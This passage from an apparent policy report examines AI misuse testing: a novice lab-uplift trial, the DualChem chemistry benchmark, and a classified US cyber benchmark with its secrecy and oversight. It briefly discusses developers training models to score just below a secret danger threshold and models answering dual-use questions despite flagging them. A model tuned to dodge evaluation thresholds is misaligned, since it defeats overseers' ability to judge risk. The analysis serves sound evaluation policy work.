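The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*P* = 0.025). This second difference meets the usual 0.05 cut-off, but the comparison is one of several and leaves out everyone who gave up, so it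 deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The clearest signs of help were in partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects and a probability for each. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more useful for deciding what to test next than as evidence of AI's effect.

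### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The trial's result is too imprecise to show that AI has no effect. On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. An official who had decided in advance that a doubling was unacceptable could not use this trial to rule it out.

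The trial does rule out a very large effect in percentage points. A standard calculation from the counts puts the AI group's true success rate between about 10 points below the internet group's and 7 points above it. The researchers had planned for a rise of 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Both figures were far too high for these novices, models and tasks.

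Whether seven points would be a small effect depends on how many people might try. If 1,000 novices with access to a laboratory tried, it would mean 70 more successes, but if only three tried, AI would probably add none.

The result also covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. AI might help a lot with those parts, or a novice might fail at them with or without AI.

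### How many people a trial needs

The results are so imprecise mainly because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers wanted 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the rise they expected if it was real, which required about 75 people per group. Given the success rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%.

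Suppose an official wants to know whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. With rates of 5% and 10%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. The trial would need about 860 people across both groups, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited.

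| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,310 |

Participants in the 2025 trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. At that rate, 860 people would spend about 127,000 hours in the laboratory. If they earned $25 an hour, their pay alone would total about $3.2 million.

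Showing that a model gives little help also takes a large trial. Suppose Heron makes no difference and the true success rate is 5% in both groups. The official would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that Heron raises the success rate by less than five percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that limit.

Testers need fewer participants if they measure a more common outcome. If half of novices reach a certain step without AI and 70% reach it with AI, about 90 people per group are enough. The official then has to show that reaching the step makes final success more likely, which is plausible for most steps but hard to quantify.

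The small laboratory pilot mentioned in the opening section led its researchers to give up on hypothesis tests and recommend detailed description instead. The 2025 trial partly supports that recommendation, since its record of steps was more informative than its count of nine successes. But an official deciding whether to restrict Heron still needs an estimate of the effect and its margin of error, which description alone doesn't provide.

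### High scores on a virology test

Experts had some reason to expect a larger effect, because models of the same generation were doing very well on written tests. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and has 279 questions, 107 of which can be answered without an image. On those 107, human experts scored 21.1%.

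That score is low partly because the scoring is strict. The test-taker must mark all of the correct statements in each question and no others. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question completely right only 21% of the time.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test, even on questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of their scores on this test. The AI group therefore had models that could outscore most virologists on the test, yet only four of its 77 members completed the central tasks.

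Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have failed to get the most from the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

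*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models often gave bad advice. It looked at the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work appeared to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt.

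Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed, so the hands-on work may have been less of a barrier than it first seemed. But these 29 were probably more able or more careful than the rest, who might not have done as well even with a workable plan.

### Do the results apply to 2026 models?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. They conclude that future trials with newer models could find more uplift, but this is a prediction, because better advice helps only if a novice can carry it out.

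The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about Heron, a late-2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and note that specialised biology tools had already improved since the trial. An official cannot use the trial to show that Heron is safe. Heron's better advice may not raise success proportionally, however, given how many people failed with a workable plan.

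Newer studies have mostly tested written or computer work. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

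The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, where the estimated gain on a typical task was 1.42-fold. The two figures measure different things, and only ten people did most of Zhang and colleagues' written problems. Still, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from such results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

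The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. A novice who rejects a correct answer or asks the wrong question does worse than one who copies what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues infer that their participants were not using the models as effectively as they could have. As people become more used to AI, novices could gain more from the same model.

A third study asked novices to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports this test of a model before its release, run by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The team had defined in advance what counted as a novice, an attack and a material improvement, and it confirmed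 a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

The study had three groups. One planned with AI from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. This let the team measure help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so part of any improvement on the second day could come from having more time.

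None of the participants tried to carry out their plans, so the experts had to estimate the chance that each would work. The laboratory trial gives some reason to be wary of such estimates, since its forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks and only 5.2% did.

### DualChem

DualChem is the cheaper kind of test. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them. A legitimate researcher might ask any of these questions, but each could also serve someone planning harm. Scale keeps the questions private.

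Scale tested more than 30 models. Their average accuracy was about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about two percentage points, so the gap between the average and best scores is much too large to be due to chance.

Scale also asked the models whether each question was dual-use. The models often identified dual-use questions correctly but still answered most of them. Whether a model identified a risk had little to do with whether it refused. The models' ratings of risk severity also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

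Not every such answer is a failure. Suppose Heron marks 400 of the questions as dual-use and answers 300 of them. The questions all have legitimate uses by design, and a chemistry lecturer would probably answer many of them too. A model that refused all 400 would be of little use to chemists. It would be worrying, though, if Heron answered questions with high risk and little benefit as readily as those with low risk and great benefit. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team saw roughly this pattern, and that refusals did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit in the way researchers would expect.

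This finding about safeguards is most useful to a developer deciding how to train a model to refuse. An official who assumes that attackers can remove the safeguards will care more about the accuracy scores.

### Why accuracy is an indirect measure of uplift

Uplift depends on what a person can already do, which a model's accuracy doesn't measure. *Introducing DualChem* reports that people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without AI and about 48% with it, an uplift of 16 percentage points.

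Two models with the same accuracy can provide very different amounts of uplift. Suppose a graduate can correctly answer 192 of the 600 questions (32%), and Heron and a rival model each correctly answer 300. Heron's 300 include all 192 that the graduate can answer, so it adds only 108. The rival's 300 are all questions the graduate gets wrong. If the graduate can always tell a right answer from a wrong one, the graduate's score rises to 50% with Heron and 82% with the rival. A graduate who copies all of either model's answers scores 50%.

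Even the 16-point gain is only indirect evidence about harm, because it measures how much AI helped people with chemistry degrees answer questions. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study uplift for novices, but the result doesn't show how much AI would help people without a chemistry degree. Novices may gain more because they know less, or less because they can't judge the answers. Scale's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error, so readers can't tell how precise the 16-point figure is.

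Each written question also counts equally toward the score, although one answer that supplies a missing step may help an attacker more than 500 others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for dangerous-capability evaluations to show how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm. To do that with DualChem, someone would have to decide which questions correspond to steps that would otherwise stop a particular attacker.

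### The two methods compared

| | Laboratory trial | DualChem's model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 153 people for an average of 148 hours each, plus staff, equipment and supplies | Experts' time to write 600 questions once, then the price of the answers |
| Speed | Eight weeks in the laboratory, with results published six months later | Probably less than a day for each new model |
| Repeatability | Difficult. Each trial needs new novices, and the models may change during it | Easy while the questions stay secret |
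| Ethics | Volunteers learn skills that could be misused, so the tasks must be harmless | No volunteers, but the questions and answers need protection |
| Closeness to the harm | People do physical work with safe substitutes | Models give written answers |

Once its questions exist, DualChem costs far less to run than a trial, which makes it much better for following progress. If each answer costs ten cents, Scale can test a new model for $60 and retest 30 models for about $1,800, roughly half of one trial participant's pay at $25 an hour. A trial can't keep up with new models in the same way. Two came out while Hong and colleagues' participants were still in the laboratory, and the AI group got access to both, so the trial did not test one fixed product.

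Ethics limits how realistic either method can be. The most convincing trial would have novices try to make a real weapon, which would teach them how. An ethics board approved Active Site's protocol, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication. Active Site's safe substitutes are a reasonable compromise, but they leave a gap between the test and the harm that more participants would not close. Benchmark writers can either leave out the most dangerous questions, as the Virology Capabilities Test does, or include them and restrict who may see the test.

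Testers could combine the two by running the benchmark on every new model and holding a trial when scores rise sharply. They would first need to know how benchmark scores relate to results in the laboratory. A guess can be badly wrong, as models that beat nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test produced no detectable rise in the trial's main outcome. One comparison can't establish the relationship, so testers would need to run trials of several models with very different scores.

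The records of a trial can also improve later benchmarks. Active Site has thousands of questions that novices asked when they were stuck, and many are badly worded or leave out important facts. Testers could put those questions to each new model and have experts grade the advice. This would cost little more than an ordinary benchmark. It would show whether the model can help someone who doesn't know what to ask, though not whether that person could follow the advice.

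### Can commercial benchmark builders serve risk testing?

DualChem is the best example so far of a commercial firm, Scale, doing this work for the US government. Scale's business includes hiring experts to write and check test material, and DualChem needed the same skills. Scale recruited the chemists, organised the reviews, kept the questions secret and ran the models. Its staff also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, which used Inspect to score models on the written benchmarks. Question writing, expert review and automated scoring appear to carry over from commercial benchmarks with little change.

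Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject. Experts from CAISI and elsewhere in the government advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to classify its questions. DualChem therefore shows that a commercial firm can build a risk benchmark with government guidance, but not that the firm could have chosen the right questions alone.

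The benchmark is also weak evidence for the argument that money spent on commercial measurement also benefits risk testing. Scale and the government signed a research agreement covering national security, among other subjects, in February 2025, and the benchmark appeared 20 months later. Scale's earlier commercial work probably sped up the project, but nobody has compared the project with a similar one by a team that had never built a commercial benchmark.

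Scale also has an interest in the answer. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. That may be true of the questions, but writing them quickly doesn't solve the harder problem of linking scores to harm. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what each AI safety evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. DualChem measured answers to chemistry questions, which supports the claims that many models can give chemists relevant help and that their refusals correspond poorly to risk. A claim that a model would help someone make a weapon requires evidence about the attacker and the physical work.

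CAISSI could test whether AI's help on DualChem questions carries over to the laboratory. A few hundred people with different levels of training would answer a sample of the questions, with and without AI, and then attempt a safe synthesis under the same conditions. If AI improved both results by similar amounts, or if gains on the questions predicted gains in the laboratory, officials would have a reason to rely on the cheaper test between trials. If neither were true, a rising DualChem score would mainly be a reason to run another trial.

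## The classified US cyber benchmark

Scale keeps DualChem's questions private but publishes the models' scores. The US government's newest test of hacking ability, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, is far more secret. Outsiders still don't know what tasks it contains, how testers run it, or what score marks a model as dangerous enough to need special handling.

### What the order requires

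The White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies were the Treasury Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

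Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, takes part. The order implies four steps:

1. While Heron is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is a covered model.
2. Officials assess Heron with the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA's director, two White House advisers and others.
3. If Heron is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to any other "trusted partner".
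4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get Heron early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, so the developer could skip all this and release Heron anyway. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the 30 days replaced a planned 90, but suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny. The government also has other powers. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they returned.

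The benchmark tests only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would also be exempt. This exemption is odd, because a test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. However, foreign developers might not have volunteered for testing anyway, and officials can still test their models after release.

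### What followed, from June to November

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. On 30 June Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

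The Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI came out in July despite the pause. K3 is a Chinese model, and Budd's letter had praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. One report is not enough to tell whether officials had made an exception for foreign models or relaxed the pause.

The agencies finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official would not say what was in the final version. The next day the White House went through it with a larger group of companies. Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and US allies are among those who don't know what it contains. Later that month the NSA's deputy director declined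 to say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's concern that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

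The refusal came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

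The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was ready. So officials were treating at least one model as covered while the rules were still in draft. They may have finished the benchmark early or made the first decisions without it.

CAISI, by now called CAISSI, was meanwhile losing its independence. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press article on ABC News added that staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. It also said that the centre's director lost the job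 within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. Participants' pay alone for the 860-person laboratory trial costed in the previous section would use about a third of that. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though it did help Scale with DualChem, which appeared in October.

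### Four things a tester can hide

A tester can keep the tasks, the method, the threshold or the results secret. The reasons differ for each, and each kind of secrecy hinders outside checking differently.

**Tasks.** Secrecy prevents contamination and keeps criminals from copying any working attacks in the benchmark. But as with AILuminate, it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tasks. Suppose the classified benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and 20 of the tasks wrongly reject every solution. Heron solves 48 and falls just below the threshold, although it solved 60% of the tasks that worked. A company with an unfairly low score on AILuminate would complain, but Heron's developer has no reason to, because the mistake lets it avoid a delay.

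The method includes the prompts, the scaffold, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Publishing the best prompts and scaffold would give attackers instructions to follow, and might also reveal how the NSA breaks into networks. But if the whole method is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough. For example, they wouldn't know if the token limit was too low to reveal an ability, which UK AISI found can happen. Publishing the size of the computing budget is harmless, since an attacker learns little from it.

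If developers knew the threshold, they could train a model to score slightly below it. But the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the companies best able to game the threshold may learn it. Developers could also infer it from the NSA's decisions. If the NSA clears a model that scores 40% on the developer's own hacking tests and designates its successor at 55%, the developer knows roughly where the threshold is. Secrecy prevents the public, which can't game the test, from checking whether officials apply the same threshold to every company or move it to help a favourite.

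**Results.** Attackers may use a published score to choose a model, and a score published before release may also reveal a company's plans. This is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker one once the model is on sale and anyone can test it. Hospitals and banks then need to know what attackers can do with it. Other testers also need a published score to compare with their own, which is one of the few ways to discover that a secret test has gone wrong.

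The other neutral tests in this report hide much less:

| Test | Tasks | Method | Threshold | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Official prompts secret | Mostly public, but not the make-up of the grader | Public grade bands | Published, though without names in the jailbreak draft |
| NIST's AITE | Secret | Public scoring rules | None | Public leaderboard |
| US cyber benchmark | Secret | Secret | Secret | Shared with developers and researchers when officials see fit |

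### The government's reasons

The framework describes how companies and the government deal with each other, so it may contain none of the four. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios in August that officials need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

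By October the government was giving a stronger reason for withholding the framework, relying partly on the national security exemption and arguing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". That exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August accounts. The seven pages may include the secret threshold, or officials may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by early November.

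The government keeps the list of trusted partners secret for commercial reasons. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies supplied for national security purposes. A bank might well not want attackers to know it is using Heron to search for holes in its systems. But early access is valuable, and without the names nobody can check whether officials hand it out fairly. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without revealing any customers.

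Critics object that the rules are both secret and voluntary. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and argued that such rules can't regulate so important a technology, Forlini reported. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria for evaluating models. In October, Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, called for federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

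### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark should stay classified and focuses on who checks it. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. The order does involve other agencies in designing the benchmark, and the "determination" it reserves for the director could mean the choice of threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, though, the NSA helps to write the test and nobody outside the government reviews it.

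FAS proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as institutions that depend on federal money but are run by contractors. FAS names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services under the FedRAMP programme. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

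FAS concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money. A second full test of every model could be impractical within the 30-day limit. The assessors could instead audit the benchmark between model tests. They would solve a sample of the tasks by hand, regrade old logs, and try to get higher scores from a model that the NSA had already tested. This audit would probably have found the 20 faulty tasks in the example above, and it would not delay any releases.

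The proposal deals better with honest mistakes than with political pressure. The agencies that run the benchmark already employ these centres, and a centre that hopes to keep a long relationship with its sponsor may hesitate to embarrass it. Its findings would presumably also be classified, so it could tell the NSA, but not the public, that the threshold had moved for no good reason.

### What the government could publish

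Officials could publish the method and its uncertainty without releasing any tasks. They might state how many tasks there are, which broad skills the tasks cover, how many attempts and tokens were allowed for each, whether the model's safeguards were off, how often the automatic grader agreed with experts, and what share of the tasks a human had solved.

Outsiders who knew the number of tasks could judge whether the test was big enough, even without knowing the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and Heron would succeed at 55% of all tasks of this kind, so it should be covered. If the benchmark is a random sample of 50 such tasks and Heron tries each one once, it has about a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold and not being covered. With 400 tasks, the chance is about 2%. Both figures stay nearly the same if the threshold is 40% or 60% and Heron is again five points above it.

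The government could also prove later that it hadn't changed the threshold. Before testing, it would write down the threshold, add some random text and publish a cryptographic hash of the document (a short code calculated from its contents). Nobody could work out the threshold from the hash, but changing a single character of the document would produce a different hash. Once the threshold is no longer sensitive, officials could release the document and anyone could check that it matches the hash. They could do the same for the list of tasks, and release old tasks for outsiders to inspect as developers fix the flaws in the attacked software.

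The public would have to take the published statement on trust until the documents came out, possibly years later. Cleared assessors could confirm that the statement was accurate, so the two proposals work better together. A hash would show only that a threshold had stayed the same, not that it was sensible. Publishing too much detail about the skills tested could also help a developer work out what to train out of a model, or reveal to a foreign government what the NSA worries about.

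### Did commercial work prepare the standards agency?

By May 2026, NIST had announced new agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A company will share an unreleased model only with a tester it trusts, and dealing with CAISI on ordinary commercial matters probably helped to build that trust. Experts from other agencies also took part in CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the security services had a way to learn its methods.

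Four weeks later, the order gave the cyber benchmark, the most sensitive test, to other agencies, although NIST's experience of testing commercial products had earned it access to models. The order requires those agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework, but it doesn't name NIST among those the NSA's director should consult before deciding.

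The NSA may have been chosen over CAISI because it knows how skilled attackers work and can handle secrets that a standards agency rarely sees. Realistic tasks may depend on both. A struggle over control would explain the choice equally well, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is correct. CAISI still has a role in the framework, according to Reuters, and the White House wanted the agency's senior staff badly enough to move them. Their skills seem to have been useful for risk testing, even though CAISI was not put in charge of it.

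The same move supports the worry that the two kinds of work compete for people. A centre this small can't easily keep writing standards at the same pace after losing three senior officials to the White House. The pause in publication may further hurt its commercial work, since buyers can't use unpublished reports and other testers can't learn from them. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. If so, the loss could be temporary.

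A tester that serves industry may also be less willing to offend it. Developers share their models with CAISSI voluntarily and could stop if its reports hurt sales. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry. Neither pressure has been shown to have affected any particular result, but with so few public reports, such an effect would be hard to detect.

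For the classified benchmark, FAS would have research centres with defence contracts do the technical checking and NIST write the public criteria. The laboratory it had earlier proposed for the Commerce Department would have done both. Dividing the work makes sense if NIST lacks clearances and knowledge of attacks. That reasoning doesn't extend to statistical practice, because the NSA needs sound sampling and grading as much as NIST does. The NSA may already follow NIST's guidance on sampling and grading, and a published method would show whether it does.
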